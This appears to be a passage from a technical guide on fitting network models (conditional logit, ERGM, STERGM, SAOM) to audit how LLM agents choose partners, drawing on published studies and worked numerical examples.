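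With timing data, the model can also let the effect of a past tie fade. An agent may return a favour within its next few tasks or not at all, while a reputation may last for the whole run. The auditor has to decide how quickly old events lose weight. *Relational event models in network science* (Butts, Lomi and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which choosing this rate arbitrarily seriously biased the results. The paper also lists free software for these models, including the R packages relevent and goldfish.

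### What LLMs chose in real networks

The most detailed application to LLMs is *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, by Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan, whose final version appeared in December 2025. Besides the experiment with two clusters, they used five real networks: Facebook friendships at Caltech, Swarthmore and the University of Chicago, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts among a company's employees.

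For each person they selected, Papachristou and Yuan deleted one existing tie. They gave an LLM the person's profile and contacts, and a list containing the deleted contact and some people with no tie to that person. The LLM then chose one person from the list. The lists had 15 candidates for the Facebook networks and 5 for the other two, and the results held with 50 and 100 candidates. The conditional logit used the logarithms of three features: the number of shared attributes, the number of shared contacts and the candidate's total number of contacts.

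An earlier version of *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* gives the coefficients for each model. Each cell below lists them in the order homophily / triadic closure / popularity.

| Model | Caltech friendships | Andorra phone calls | Company calls and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 / −0.06 / 0.20 | 0.21 / −0.24 / 0.53 | −0.94 / −0.02 / 1.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2.13 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 3.47 / −0.09 / 0.54 | −0.85 / 0.87 / 1.38 |
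| GPT-4 | 1.95 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 3.45 / −0.22 / 0.21 | −1.84 / 0.94 / 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.46 | 1.94 / −0.15 / 0.54 | −2.44 / 1.13 / 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.43 / 0.84 / 0.28 | 3.92 / −0.04 / 0.38 | −0.36 / 0.71 / 1.04 |

Popularity has a positive coefficient everywhere. Homophily is positive in the friendship and phone networks and negative in the company network. Triadic closure is mostly positive but turns slightly negative in the phone network, where people's contacts rarely know each other. Papachristou and Yuan conclude that homophily is consistently the strongest influence. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but in the company network popularity has a larger coefficient than homophily, in absolute value, for three of the five models.

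The negative sign on "same rank" in the company network probably reflects status. The profiles distinguished only managers from subordinates, and the LLMs' stated reasons showed subordinates seeking managers to advance their careers. In a model with a "same rank" feature but no "is a manager" feature, this will appear as a preference for people unlike oneself. Auditors who left out reputation could make the same mistake about base models.

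GPT-4's choices at Caltech also show how much the features overlap. The popularity coefficient was 0.50 when popularity was the only feature in the model, −0.02 with triadic closure added, and 0.41 with homophily added as well. Homophily alone and triadic closure alone explained the choices almost equally well. Homophily's larger contribution is visible only in the model with all three features, where dropping it worsens the fit over three times as much as dropping triadic closure.

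In the earlier version, GPT-4o Mini's results for Chicago are identical to its results for Swarthmore, which is probably a copying error. The standard errors also look far too small, apparently because the formula divides by the number of choices twice. For example, a coefficient of −0.06 with a standard error of 0.006 is not marked as statistically significant, although it is ten standard errors from zero. Differences between models' coefficients don't by themselves show which model has the stronger preference, since coefficients also shrink when a model chooses more randomly.

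Papachristou and Yuan then replaced the random lists with the top picks of a simple recommender system. The three effects mostly stayed in the same order, but the strongest one, which was homophily in the Facebook networks and popularity in the company, usually grew. The agents' preferences and the recommender's picks reinforced each other.

To compare the LLMs with people, they surveyed 203 US adults. One hundred played a college student looking for friends, and 103 played an employee making contacts at work. Each saw three candidates, described by similarity, number of contacts and number of shared contacts, and picked one. The five LLMs answered the same questions. In both settings, the three effects had the same order of strength for people and for LLMs. Two unrelated orders of three effects would match one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that people and LLMs choose alike.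 The predicted probabilities are more informative. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, those for people and LLMs differed by less than 0.32 in every case and typically by less than 0.10.

The LLMs ranked the three criteria much more consistently than the people did. In *Human nature also manifests in AI*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Papachristou says this could be a concern because human preferences are generally more diverse. For an operator, this means a small bias may push many agents towards the same partners.

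The study shows that a conditional logit can identify several influences on LLMs' choices at once. However, all five LLMs date from 2023 or 2024, so the coefficients are weak evidence about current systems. The LLMs also chose on behalf of fictional or real people, and no candidate had a base model, so the study does not test whether agents prefer partners that run on their own model.

### When the log is not enough

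An auditor can use a conditional logit instead of modelling the whole network when one sender at a time chooses from a known list, the log records what the sender saw, and the sender can make the tie alone. In four situations, the auditor needs more than a conditional logit.

The most common obstacle to modelling each choice is a missing log, since a public platform may offer only snapshots of the network. A stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM) treats the choices between snapshots as unobserved and simulates them, while an exponential random graph model (ERGM) can work from a single snapshot.

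Simultaneous choices are a problem only if they affect each other. When all agents choose in the same round without communicating, the auditor can compute every feature from the network at the start of the round. But if two agents exchange messages and agree to work together, neither choice came first, and treating one as the cause of the other would be arbitrary. Relational event models have the same limitation because they assume that no two events happen at once.

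Some ties form only if both agents agree. If the log records both proposals and replies, the auditor can fit a conditional logit to the proposals and a yes-or-no regression to the replies. If it records only the resulting partnerships, the auditor can't tell a rejected proposal from one that was never made. Stadtfeld and Block mention an earlier version of the dynamic network actor model for such ties, which include treaties between countries. Consent may matter less for LLMs that accept every offer. In Papachristou and Yuan's test of homophily, the chosen agent had to confirm the tie and always did.

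Finally, the operator may care about the resulting structure, such as whether agents' slight preference for partners that run on the same model will split the pool into two camps. The auditor cannot tell this from the coefficients alone, but can use them to simulate a new network choice by choice after also specifying who acts, which candidates they see and when ties end. Butts and colleagues describe a study in which researchers simulated the communication network from the emergency response to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, using different sets of mechanisms to see which ones produced the central coordinators. If the model omits something that affects agents' choices, the simulated network can have the wrong structure even when the model predicts single choices well.

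## Fitting an exponential random graph model to a network

An ERGM assigns a probability to every network that could exist among a given set of agents. The formula is

P(Y = y) = exp(θ₁g₁(y) + θ₂g₂(y) + …) / κ(θ)

- Y is the network treated as a random outcome, and y is one particular network, such as the matrix that the auditor observed.
- Each g(y) is a statistic, usually a count of some feature of y: its ties, its mutual pairs, its same-model ties.
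- Each θ is the coefficient of one statistic. If it is positive, networks with more of that feature are more probable, other things being equal.
- κ(θ) is the normalising constant. It is the sum of the numerator over every possible network, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*ergm 4* (Krivitsky, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes the most widely used software for these models, a package for the statistical language R. The paper also gives a more general formula for ties with values, such as the number of tasks one agent has delegated to another.

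### From the whole network to one tie

An auditor rarely cares about the probability of a whole network, but the formula also gives the probability of a single tie. Take two agents, i and j, and hold every other tie fixed. Let y₁ be the network with a tie from i to j, and y₀ the same network without it. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

P(y₁) / P(y₀) = exp(θ₁[g₁(y₁) − g₁(y₀)] + θ₂[g₂(y₁) − g₂(y₀)] + …)

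The differences in square brackets are change statistics. Each one is the amount by which adding the tie raises a count. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of the tie, given the rest of the network:

log-odds = θ₁δ₁ + θ₂δ₂ + …

where δ₁ is the change in the first count, δ₂ the change in the second, and so on.

Suppose the fitted coefficients are −3.0 for edges (the number of ties), 1.5 for mutual pairs and 0.6 for same-model ties. Adding a tie from agent i to agent j raises the number of edges by 1. It raises the number of mutual pairs by 1 only if j already has a tie to i, and the number of same-model ties by 1 only if the two agents share a base model.

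| Situation | Log-odds | Probability of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Same model only | −3.0 + 0.6 = −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Reciprocated only | −3.0 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Both | −3.0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9 | 28.9% |

Sharing a model multiplies the odds of a tie from i to j by exp(0.6), or 1.8, whether or not j has a tie to i. The marginal effect on the probability of the tie is 3.6 percentage points if j has no tie to i and 10.7 points if it does.

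These coefficients also show how much leaving out reciprocity can distort the estimate of homophily. For a pair of agents on different models, the formula gives relative weights of 1 to no ties, exp(−3.0) to each of the two possible single ties, and exp(−4.5) to ties in both directions. The tie from i to j therefore exists in 5.5% of such pairs. The same calculation gives 10.5% for agents on the same model. An auditor who compared only these two percentages would estimate a same-model coefficient of 0.70 instead of 0.60.

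### Terms for the five effects

An ERGM term is a statistic that the analyst chooses to include. For an audit of partner choice, the main ones in the ergm package are:

| Purpose | Term | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | edges | All ties |
| Homophily | nodematch | Ties between agents on the same model |
| Sender attribute | nodeofactor or nodeocov | Ties sent by agents on a given model, or the senders' ratings added up over all ties |
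| Receiver attribute, including status | nodeifactor or nodeicov | The same for receivers |
| Reciprocity | mutual | Pairs with ties in both directions |
| Popularity | gwidegree | Ties received, with each further tie to the same agent counting for less |
| Triadic closure | gwesp | Ties between agents with shared partners, with each further partner counting for less |

The sender and receiver terms keep general differences between models out of the homophily estimate, as the column for model A does in a conditional logit.

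Terms can also combine two effects. Krivitsky and colleagues fitted a model to an example network of school friendships and estimated coefficients of −3.25 for edges, 3.24 for mutual pairs and −0.91 for each grade of difference between two pupils. A further −0.41 per grade applied when the friendship was mutual. By these estimates, a pupil names someone who has named them about 50% of the time if they are in the same grade and 21% if they are one grade apart. Without the extra term, the second figure would be 29%. An auditor could use a similar term to test whether agents are more likely to delegate back to agents that share their base model.

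The last two terms in the table use geometric weights. With a plain count of triangles, each partner that two agents share would raise the log-odds of a tie between them by the same amount. With a coefficient of 0.8, ten shared partners would multiply the odds by almost 3,000. Because each new tie can close several triangles and make other ties more likely, models with this term often put most of their probability on nearly empty or nearly complete networks, a failure known as degeneracy. *Forge* (Sun and Kejriwal, 2026) excludes plain triangle counts from its automated search for terms for this reason.

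In *New Specifications*, Snijders, Pattison and colleagues proposed statistics that reduce the problem by giving each additional tie or shared partner less weight than the one before. In gwesp, the first shared partner counts as 1, the second as r, the third as r², and so on, where r lies between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5, ten shared partners count for almost 2 in total, so a coefficient of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the tie by about 5. The tie can also be a side of other triangles, which adds somewhat to its change statistic. The analyst can either fix the decay parameter, which sets r, or have the software estimate it, as CRAN's *Package 'ergm'* explains for a closely related term.

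The popularity term, gwidegree, is easy to misread because a positive coefficient favours receivers with few incoming ties and a negative one favours popular receivers. With r set to 0.5, an agent's first incoming tie adds 1 to the statistic, its second adds 0.5 and its third adds 0.25. The term also has almost the same effect for all popular agents. With a coefficient of −1, the log-odds of a tie to an agent are 0.97 higher if it already has five incoming ties than if it has none, but only a further 0.03 higher if it has fifty.

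### How the software estimates the coefficients

To calculate κ(θ) directly, the software would have to add up the numerator for every possible network. Five agents have 20 possible ties, which gives 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks. With 60 agents, there are 3,540 possible ties, and the number of possible networks has 1,066 digits. In the worked example, the sum splits into one small sum for each pair of agents. Popularity and closure terms prevent this split because they make ties in different pairs depend on one another.

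Simulation-based maximum likelihood avoids the sum:

1. The software starts with a rough guess at the coefficients.
2. It simulates networks from that guess by repeatedly picking a pair of agents and considering whether to add or remove a tie. It needs only the change statistics for this, because κ(θ) cancels.
3. It compares the average counts in the simulated networks with the observed ones. If the real network has 40 mutual pairs and the simulated ones average 31, the mutual coefficient is probably too low.
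4. It adjusts the coefficients and simulates again, until the averages match the observed counts.
5. It works out standard errors from how much the counts vary, and vary together, across the simulated networks.

Successive simulated networks differ by at most one tie, so the software keeps only some of them. Resch and Handcock (2026), in *Assessing variational likelihood estimation in network formation models*, discarded the first 100,000 steps and then kept one network in every 1,000. The procedure forces the match in step 4, so that match is not evidence that the model is good. A test of fit has to use features that the model did not include.

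Pseudolikelihood is a much faster method. It calculates the probability of each tie given all the others, then multiplies these probabilities as if the ties were independent. This amounts to a logistic regression with change statistics as the predictors. If the ties are independent, it gives the exact maximum-likelihood estimate. Otherwise, it can bias the coefficients, and its usual standard errors tend to be too small.

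Resch and Handcock used both pseudolikelihood and simulation to fit models to 1,000 simulated networks of 100 nodes with known coefficients. The two methods gave almost identical estimates on average. For homophily, which had a true value of 2, the averages were 2.003 with pseudolikelihood and 2.005 with simulation. But the networks implied by the pseudolikelihood estimates had an average of 937 triangles, compared with 118 for both the simulation-based estimates and the true coefficients. A set of extreme results caused this gap, so most pseudolikelihood fits were closer to the true figure than the average was.

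In earlier research that Resch and Handcock describe, simulation improved on pseudolikelihood mainly in estimating effects like closure, and much less in estimating homophily. An auditor who wants to separate homophily from closure needs good estimates of both. Resch and Handcock recommend using pseudolikelihood for the starting guess and simulation for the final estimates. With 2,000 nodes, a pseudolikelihood fit took 1.2 minutes and a simulation-based fit took about 300 minutes. Byshkin, Stivala and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Maximum Likelihood Estimation via Equilibrium Expectation for Large Network Data*, propose a faster way to find maximum likelihood estimates for large networks.

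### When agents must pick a fixed number of partners

Suppose every agent in a simulation must pick exactly five partners. An ordinary ERGM would assign probability to networks in which some agents pick two and others nine, although the simulation could never produce them. The auditor has to restrict the model to networks that were possible. The ergm package's odegrees constraint does this. According to the R Project's *Preserve outdegree for directed networks*, it keeps each agent's number of outgoing ties fixed and lets the number of incoming ties vary.

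Under this constraint, an agent can add one partner only by dropping another. The log-odds of choosing j over k depend on the difference between their change statistics, so the edges coefficient cancels. With the coefficients from the worked example, a candidate that shares the sender's model and has chosen the sender is exp(2.1), or 8.2, times as likely to be the sender's partner as a candidate with neither feature. The constrained ERGM is very close to the conditional logit, except that it uses each candidate's other ties in the finished network instead of those at the moment of choice.

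The instruction fixed both the total number of ties and the number that agents on each model send, so the auditor can no longer estimate the edges coefficient or tell whether agents on one model send more ties than others. The R Project's *test constraints* (2025) shows that the package warns it will ignore the edges term when a constraint holds the number of ties constant.

If agents were told to choose at most five partners, the auditor should instead set a maximum with the package's bd constraint. An agent that has used all five choices may have been willing to work with a sixth candidate. *Likelihoods for fixed rank nomination networks* (2012) shows that treating such missing ties as rejections can give wrong estimates. A method that accounted for the limit but ignored how people ranked their choices did about as well as one that used the rankings, provided the limit was small relative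 to the size of the network. The study used a different kind of regression model, but it suggests that ERGMs could treat limited choices in a similar way.

The model also needs a constraint for candidate sets. If a sender saw 12 of the other 59 agents, it could not have formed ties to the remaining 47, and the auditor should fix those ties at zero. The R Project's *Sample Space Constraints for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models* lists the fixallbut constraint, which lets only specified ties vary.

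### Separating new ties from lasting ones

Ties can be common because agents form many of them or because they keep them for a long time. Suppose that each week an agent forms a tie with 2% of the same-model agents it has no tie to, and drops 10% of its existing same-model ties. In the long run, it will have ties to about 17% of same-model agents. The share will be the same if it forms ties at 4% a week and drops 20%. Its ties last ten weeks on average in the first case and five in the second, but you can't tell the two cases apart from a single snapshot of the network.

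Krivitsky and Handcock (2010), in *A Separable Model for Dynamic Networks*, developed the separable temporal ERGM, or STERGM, to distinguish these processes. Earlier ERGMs for networks over time could use one coefficient for both, so a higher same-group coefficient made ties within a group form more often and also last longer. A STERGM compares two successive waves and fits two ERGMs with separate coefficients:

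- The formation model looks at pairs without a tie in the first wave and estimates which of them gain one.
- The dissolution model looks at pairs with a tie in the first wave and estimates which of them keep it.

Change statistics work as before within each model. *Tempus Volat, Hora Fugit* (2019) points out that the name "dissolution model" is misleading, because a positive coefficient means that ties are less likely to end.

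A STERGM assumes that, given the network in one wave, tie formation and dissolution do not affect each other before the next wave. Agents that drop one partner to make room for another violate this assumption, which is a reason to be careful when applying the model to simulations that limit the number of partners.

### Follow ties on Chirper.ai

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) is one of the few published studies to apply the ERGM family to LLM agents. It examines Chirper.ai, a site similar to X where LLM agents write all the posts. A human writes a short description of each agent and can then only watch.

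Fadaei and colleagues used data from 1 May 2023 to 28 April 2024, covering 74,889 agents, more than 140 million posts and about 1.6 million follows. They kept the 20,080 agents that posted mainly in English, had written at least 100 posts and passed a filter on profile gender. These agents had formed 824,505 ties by the last week.

Each week, GPT-4o mini scored each agent's posts from 0 (most stereotypically masculine language) to 100 (most stereotypically feminine). In a check on 1,000 Twitter users, it identified the user's recorded gender 84% of the time. The agents' scores often rose and fell from week to week, so homophily here means a tendency to follow accounts whose current language is similarly gendered.

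The researchers divided the year into six blocks of eight weeks and a final block of four. For each block they fitted a formation model with three terms: edges, mutual ties and the absolute difference between two agents' scores. They could not model dissolution because the data did not record unfollowing.

In weeks 1–8, the odds ratio for the difference in scores was 0.825, so the odds of a new follow were 17.5% lower when the gap between two agents was one standard deviation wider. In weeks 9–16, the ratio was above 1 but not statistically significant. In weeks 17–32, it was above 1 and significant, so agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts unlike themselves. It fell below 1 again towards the end of the year.

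Meanwhile, overall assortativity, measured as the correlation between followers' scores and those of the accounts they followed, was positive every week and well above that in random networks with similar numbers of ties per agent. An auditor who tracked only assortativity would have missed the reversal because the weekly networks were cumulative. A tie from week 2 still counted in week 30, so the network as a whole could remain homophilous while new ties leaned the other way.

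Fadaei and colleagues also tested whether agents become more like the accounts they follow. They regressed each agent's weekly change in score on its previous score and the average previous score of the accounts it followed, controlling for stable differences between agents and for shocks common to all agents in a given week. Because agents and the accounts they follow can affect each other, they also ran a version that used the scores of accounts two steps away to isolate the effect of the followed accounts on the agent.

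In both versions, influence was positive and significant in weeks 33–48. An agent's weekly change was 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations higher in the simple version, and 0.07 to 0.25 higher in the second, when the average score of the accounts it followed was one standard deviation higher. The larger estimates depend on the assumption that accounts two steps away affect an agent only through the accounts it follows, which might not hold if agents also see posts by accounts they don't follow. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that selection came first and influence later.

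The evidence for early homophily in new ties fits with a separate study of the platform, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which found that agents tended to follow accounts whose posts were already similar to their own. But this also suggests that the gender score may partly reflect topic. GPT-4o mini gave a score of 20 to an agent that posted about extreme sports, and in another case it cited adventure and archaeology as masculine themes. Agents that follow others with the same interests could therefore appear to sort by gender.

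The reversal is harder to interpret. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that gender similarity mattered less as the network became denser. However, the platform also switched from OpenAI's GPT models to open-source ones around July 2023, in the second block and just before the significant reversal, so the agents may have behaved differently because they ran on different models.

The model also treated every unlinked pair of active agents as a possible tie, but the platform offered each agent only a small set of possible actions, typically drawn from recent activity. Even by the last week, only about 0.2% of possible ties existed, and agents had probably never seen most of the accounts they did not follow. The odds ratios therefore reflect both what the platform showed agents and what they chose.

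Fadaei and colleagues estimated the STERGM using only pseudolikelihood. This is a fairly minor concern with these three terms, because the only dependence in the model is between the two ties in each pair of agents. The lack of terms for popularity and triadic closure matters more, because follower counts were very unequal and clustering was higher than in random networks. The researchers also did not report a goodness-of-fit test for the STERGM, so it is unclear whether the model could reproduce these features.

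Either omission could change the result. If the accounts that gained the most followers in weeks 17–32 had unusually masculine or feminine scores, most of their new followers would be unlike them, and the odds ratio could rise above 1 even if no agent preferred accounts unlike itself. Popular accounts with average scores would lower the odds ratio, which would look like homophily. Closure could also produce apparent homophily if agents found new accounts through the similar ones they already followed. Refitting the model with terms for follower counts, shared partners and the receiver's own score would show whether the reversal remains.

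## Fitting a stochastic actor-oriented model to successive snapshots

A STERGM compares two waves without modelling what happened between them. If two agents have ties to each other in the second wave but had none in the first, one of them probably formed its tie first and the other responded, but the snapshots don't show which one was first. A stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM) takes the first wave as given and simulates the unobserved changes one at a time, so that each agent reacts to the network that the previous change produced.

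No one seems to have published a SAOM fitted to ties among LLM agents, so the evidence on how SAOMs perform comes from people, countries and simulated data.

### Who gets to act

The model separates how often an agent can change its ties from what it does when it can. The rate function covers the first part:

λᵢ = ρ exp(α₁u₁ᵢ + α₂u₂ᵢ + …)

- λᵢ is the rate at which agent i gets opportunities to act.
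- ρ is the basic rate for the period between two waves.
- Each u is a feature of the agent, such as its number of ties, and each α is the coefficient of one feature.

Suppose 45 agents on model A average ten opportunities each per period and 15 agents on model B average five each. The total is 525, so the next opportunity goes to an A agent with probability 450/525, or about 86%. Most analyses give every actor the same rate. The number of hours between waves doesn't matter, because the rate ρ adjusts to the amount of change.

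### One ministep

An opportunity to act is called a ministep. The agent can add a tie, drop a tie or change nothing. In a pool of 60, that makes 60 options, since each of the other 59 agents is either a tie to add or a tie to drop. The evaluation function gives a score to the network that each option would produce:

fᵢ(x) = β₁s₁ᵢ(x) + β₂s₂ᵢ(x) + …

Each s is a count from agent i's point of view, and each β is a coefficient. With xᵢⱼ equal to 1 if i has a tie to j and 0 otherwise, some common counts are:

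- outdegree, Σ xᵢⱼ, the number of ties that i sends;
- reciprocity, Σ xᵢⱼxⱼᵢ, the number of those ties that the receiver returns;
- same model, Σ xᵢⱼmᵢⱼ, where mᵢⱼ is 1 if the two agents share a base model;
- popularity, Σ xᵢⱼx₊ⱼ, where x₊ⱼ is the number of ties that j receives.

The probability that the agent picks the option leading to network x′ is

P(x′) = exp(fᵢ(x′)) / Σ exp(fᵢ(x″)), summed over every network x″ that i can reach in one ministep.

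This is the conditional logit again, with dropping a tie and doing nothing among the options.

Take an agent with no ties and four candidates. The coefficients are −2.0 for outdegree, 1.6 for reciprocity and 0.5 for same model.

| Option | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 31.9% |
| Add a same-model agent that has chosen it | −2.0 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.11 | 35.3% |
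| Add a different-model agent that has chosen it | −2.0 + 1.6 = −0.4 | 0.67 | 21.4% |
| Add a same-model stranger | −2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 0.22 | 7.1% |
| Add a different-model stranger | −2.0 | 0.14 | 4.3% |

Suppose the agent adds a tie to the same-model agent that has chosen it. If nothing else has changed by its next opportunity, it will drop that tie with a probability of 31% and change nothing with a probability of 34%. If its only tie were instead to a different-model stranger, it would drop that tie with a probability of 71%, because doing so would raise its score by 2.0.

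The outdegree coefficient works like the intercept in a regression, and it depends on the size of the candidate pool. With 59 candidates instead of four, an A agent that nobody has chosen would keep its ties unchanged at only 8% of its opportunities. The coefficient has to be lower to keep a network that large sparse.

The language of choice is partly figurative. Ripley, Snijders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manual for RSiena*, the guide to the standard software, that the model does not assume that actors really make decisions. A good fit would not show that an LLM agent weighs its options as the model describes.

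### Finding the coefficients

If an auditor could see every ministep, they could estimate the choice part much like a conditional logit. Snijders (2017), in *Stochastic Actor-Oriented Models for Network Dynamics*, describes the SAOM as this kind of regression with a lot of missing data. The software makes up for the missing ministeps by simulating them:

1. It starts from the first wave.
2. It draws a random waiting time until the next opportunity, which tends to be shorter when the agents' combined rate is higher.
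3. If the period has ended, it stops.
4. Otherwise it picks an agent in proportion to the agents' rates, and then one of that agent's options using the choice formula.
5. It updates the network and returns to step 2.

The usual way to estimate the coefficients is the method of moments. It looks for values at which the simulated networks match the observed second wave on average. Each coefficient has one count to match:

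E[sₖ(simulated second wave), given the first wave] = sₖ(observed second wave)

Here sₖ is the count for effect k, summed over all agents. For the basic rate, the software matches the number of ties that differ between the two waves. With more than two waves, it sums the counts for each effect over all periods.

RSiena, the standard software, does this in three phases. It first estimates roughly how much each count responds to each coefficient. It then simulates a network, compares the counts with their targets and adjusts the coefficients a little, many times over. Ceoldo, Snijders and Wit (2023), in *Stochastic Actor Oriented Model with Random Effects*, write the adjustment as

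β_new = β_old − ε D⁻¹ (simulated counts − observed counts),

where D holds the estimated responses and ε sets the size of the step. Suppose the observed network has 190 same-model ties, a simulated one has 172, and raising the coefficient by 1 would add about 90. Ignoring the other coefficients, a step size of 0.2 raises the same-model coefficient by 0.2 × 18/90, or 0.04. A single simulated network may miss its target by chance, so the software shrinks the steps as it goes and averages the later values.

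In the last phase, the software holds the coefficients fixed, simulates many more networks and checks whether the counts match their targets. For each count, it divides the average deviation from the target by the standard deviation across simulations. If the simulated networks average 191 same-model ties, one more than the target, with a standard deviation of 15, the ratio is 1/15, or 0.07. Ripley and colleagues require every such ratio to be below 0.1 in absolute value, and the overall maximum convergence ratio, which checks all the counts together, to be below 0.25. If either check fails, the auditor should run the estimation again from the latest values. As with an ERGM, passing these checks shows only that the software has found coefficients that reproduce the target counts on average.

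A maximum-likelihood version also exists, but Ceoldo and colleagues say likelihood-based methods take more than ten times as long to compute. To test whether an effect is real, analysts divide its coefficient by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. Snijders notes that nobody has proved this test valid for SAOMs, although extensive simulations support it.

His example uses friendships among 129 pupils at a school in the west of Scotland, who named up to six friends in each of three waves. The model estimated about 13 opportunities per pupil to change a tie in the first period and 10 in the second. These exceed the number of visible changes because pupils can leave their ties alone or reverse a change before the next wave. The same-gender coefficient was 0.636, which makes a same-gender candidate 1.9 times as likely to be picked as an otherwise identical one.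 The popularity coefficient was slightly negative (−0.055), so with reciprocity (3.297), triadic closure (1.856) and several other effects included, pupils showed no extra attraction to those whom many others had already named.

### How many waves, and how far apart

The model needs at least two snapshots. With more than two, it normally keeps the coefficients the same throughout but lets the basic rate differ between periods. An auditor who updates the agents' instructions halfway through a run should therefore let the coefficients change at that point or fit the two halves separately.

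The waves must differ enough to reveal the agents' preferences, but not so much that the first wave no longer helps to explain the second. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of ties present in both waves divided by the number present in either. If each wave has 300 ties and they share 180, the index is 180/420, or 0.43. The usual rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.3. If the auditor refits the model with differently spaced waves, the evaluation coefficients should stay about the same, apart from random error, and the estimated rates should be close to the number of opportunities the program gave each agent.

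Ties also have to last, so the auditor needs standing lists of partners or a time window that turns delegations into ties.

Missing data should be less of a problem than in surveys. Ripley and colleagues regard more than 20% missing as too much, but an auditor could reach that level if many agents crashed or returned answers that the program couldn't read. The software has a separate option for agents that join or leave during a run.

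### Making ties and keeping them

If the model has only an evaluation function, anything that makes an agent more likely to add a tie also makes it less likely to drop that tie, and the effect on the score is the same size in both cases. That may be wrong for LLM agents. An agent might ignore other agents' base models when it looks for partners but still be slower to drop a partner that shares its base model.

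RSiena can separate the two with a creation function, which applies only when an agent adds a tie, and an endowment function, which applies only when it might drop one. Suppose that sharing a model adds a further 1.0 to the loss from dropping a tie. In the worked example, the probability that the agent drops its new same-model partner at the next opportunity falls from 31% to 14%, while its preferences among new candidates stay the same. An effect can appear in at most two of the three functions, because the third would be redundant.

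Splitting an effect takes more data, so Ripley and colleagues recommend starting with the evaluation function, but the split can be informative. In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) found that reciprocity and triadic closure in the Scottish friendships reinforced each other when pupils made ties but partly substituted for each other when pupils kept them. Gotthardt and Steglich found this contrast by calculating changes in probability, as it was not apparent from the coefficients.

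In a SAOM, unlike in a STERGM, dropping one partner can affect the choice of another before the next wave, so a SAOM is better suited to agents that can have only a limited number of partners. The auditor can set this limit in the software, as Snijders did in limiting pupils to six friends, so that an agent at the limit has to drop a partner before adding another.

### When traits change too

An agent's base model usually stays fixed during a run, but traits such as its reputation, opinions or writing style may change. These changes may depend on its partners and may also affect whom it chooses. A co-evolution SAOM models both effects. For each trait, it adds a rate function for the agent's opportunities to change the trait and an evaluation function to score the result. At each opportunity, the trait can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same.

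Suppose that agents rate their own tolerance for risk from 1 to 5, and that the model lowers a rating's score by 0.8 for each point of distance from the partners' average. An agent at 3 whose partners are all at 4 then has a 61% chance of moving to 4, a 27% chance of staying at 3 and a 12% chance of moving to 2. The network part of the model can include an effect for choosing partners with similar ratings. Estimating both parts together helps to distinguish agents that choose similar partners from agents that become similar to the partners they have.

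Whetsell and Yang (2026), in *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations*, fitted a stochastic actor-oriented model to data on 172 countries from 1993 to 2022. Countries that were more central in the network later produced research with more impact, and countries with more impact later gained collaborators. Impact mattered more when countries chose distant partners and less when they shared a language. Whetsell and Yang suggest that countries rely on visible measures of quality when they know little else about a partner. LLM agents might likewise rely more on a published rating when they have never worked with a candidate, and an auditor could test this by combining the status effect with the record of past work.

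Fadaei and colleagues fitted separate models of following and influence to data from Chirper.ai. A co-evolution SAOM would be the natural way to combine them, but it would require a record of unfollowing and a much smaller sample. The language score would also have to be coarser, because the standard version of the model works best with about two to five levels.

The same approach can model two kinds of tie at once, such as delegating and recommending. Snijders describes a study that tracked both bullying and defending among 354 children in three schools. Children who defended a victim were more likely to be targeted later by the same bully. Modelling either network alone would not have shown this pattern.

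### Do the assumptions hold for LLM agents?

The model assumes that ties change one at a time. As *Maximum likelihood estimation for social network dynamics* (2010) explains, this means actors cannot swap one tie for another in a single move, coordinate their changes or bargain over ties. A simulation can enforce this by giving agents separate turns and accepting one change per turn. The assumption fails when the prompt requires a complete team in one reply, since the agent may then choose members for how well they fit together.

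It can also fail when agents act in rounds. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes an experiment with ten agents running on Claude 2.1. In each round, an agent had to send an invitation to any agent it wanted to interact with. If agents send their invitations at the same time, they can't react to each other's until the next round, whereas in a SAOM each agent could respond to the invitations sent before its own. Some SAOMs handle ties that need both sides' consent, but the auditor has to choose one deliberately.

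The model assumes that an agent sees the whole network and, at each ministep, compares every change open to it. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model*, Leifeld and Cranmer (2015) doubt that people can do this except in very small groups, since even 150 people form 11,175 pairs. An LLM agent could read a list of that length, but most simulations show it only a few candidates.

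A simple case shows the size of the resulting error. Suppose an agent on model B, in the pool with 14 other B agents and 45 A agents, has to pick one partner and is twice as likely to pick a given B agent as a given A agent. If it sees everyone, it picks a B agent 38% of the time. If it sees six random candidates, this falls to 35%, because some lists contain few B agents or none. An analyst who assumed that it saw everyone would conclude that it was only 1.8 times as likely to pick a given B agent as a given A agent.

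A SAOM can treat some ties as impossible, which solves the problem if each agent has the same candidates throughout a period. If the program draws a new list of candidates for every choice, this doesn't help, and a conditional logit on the log is the better tool.

**A SAOM has no memory beyond the current network.** It treats a partner that an agent dropped last week for failing a task the same as a stranger. Many LLM agents keep a record of past conversations and would treat the two very differently. The agents in the Claude 2.1 experiment tended to return to the same peers instead of trying new ones, which could reflect either memory or the effect of existing ties.

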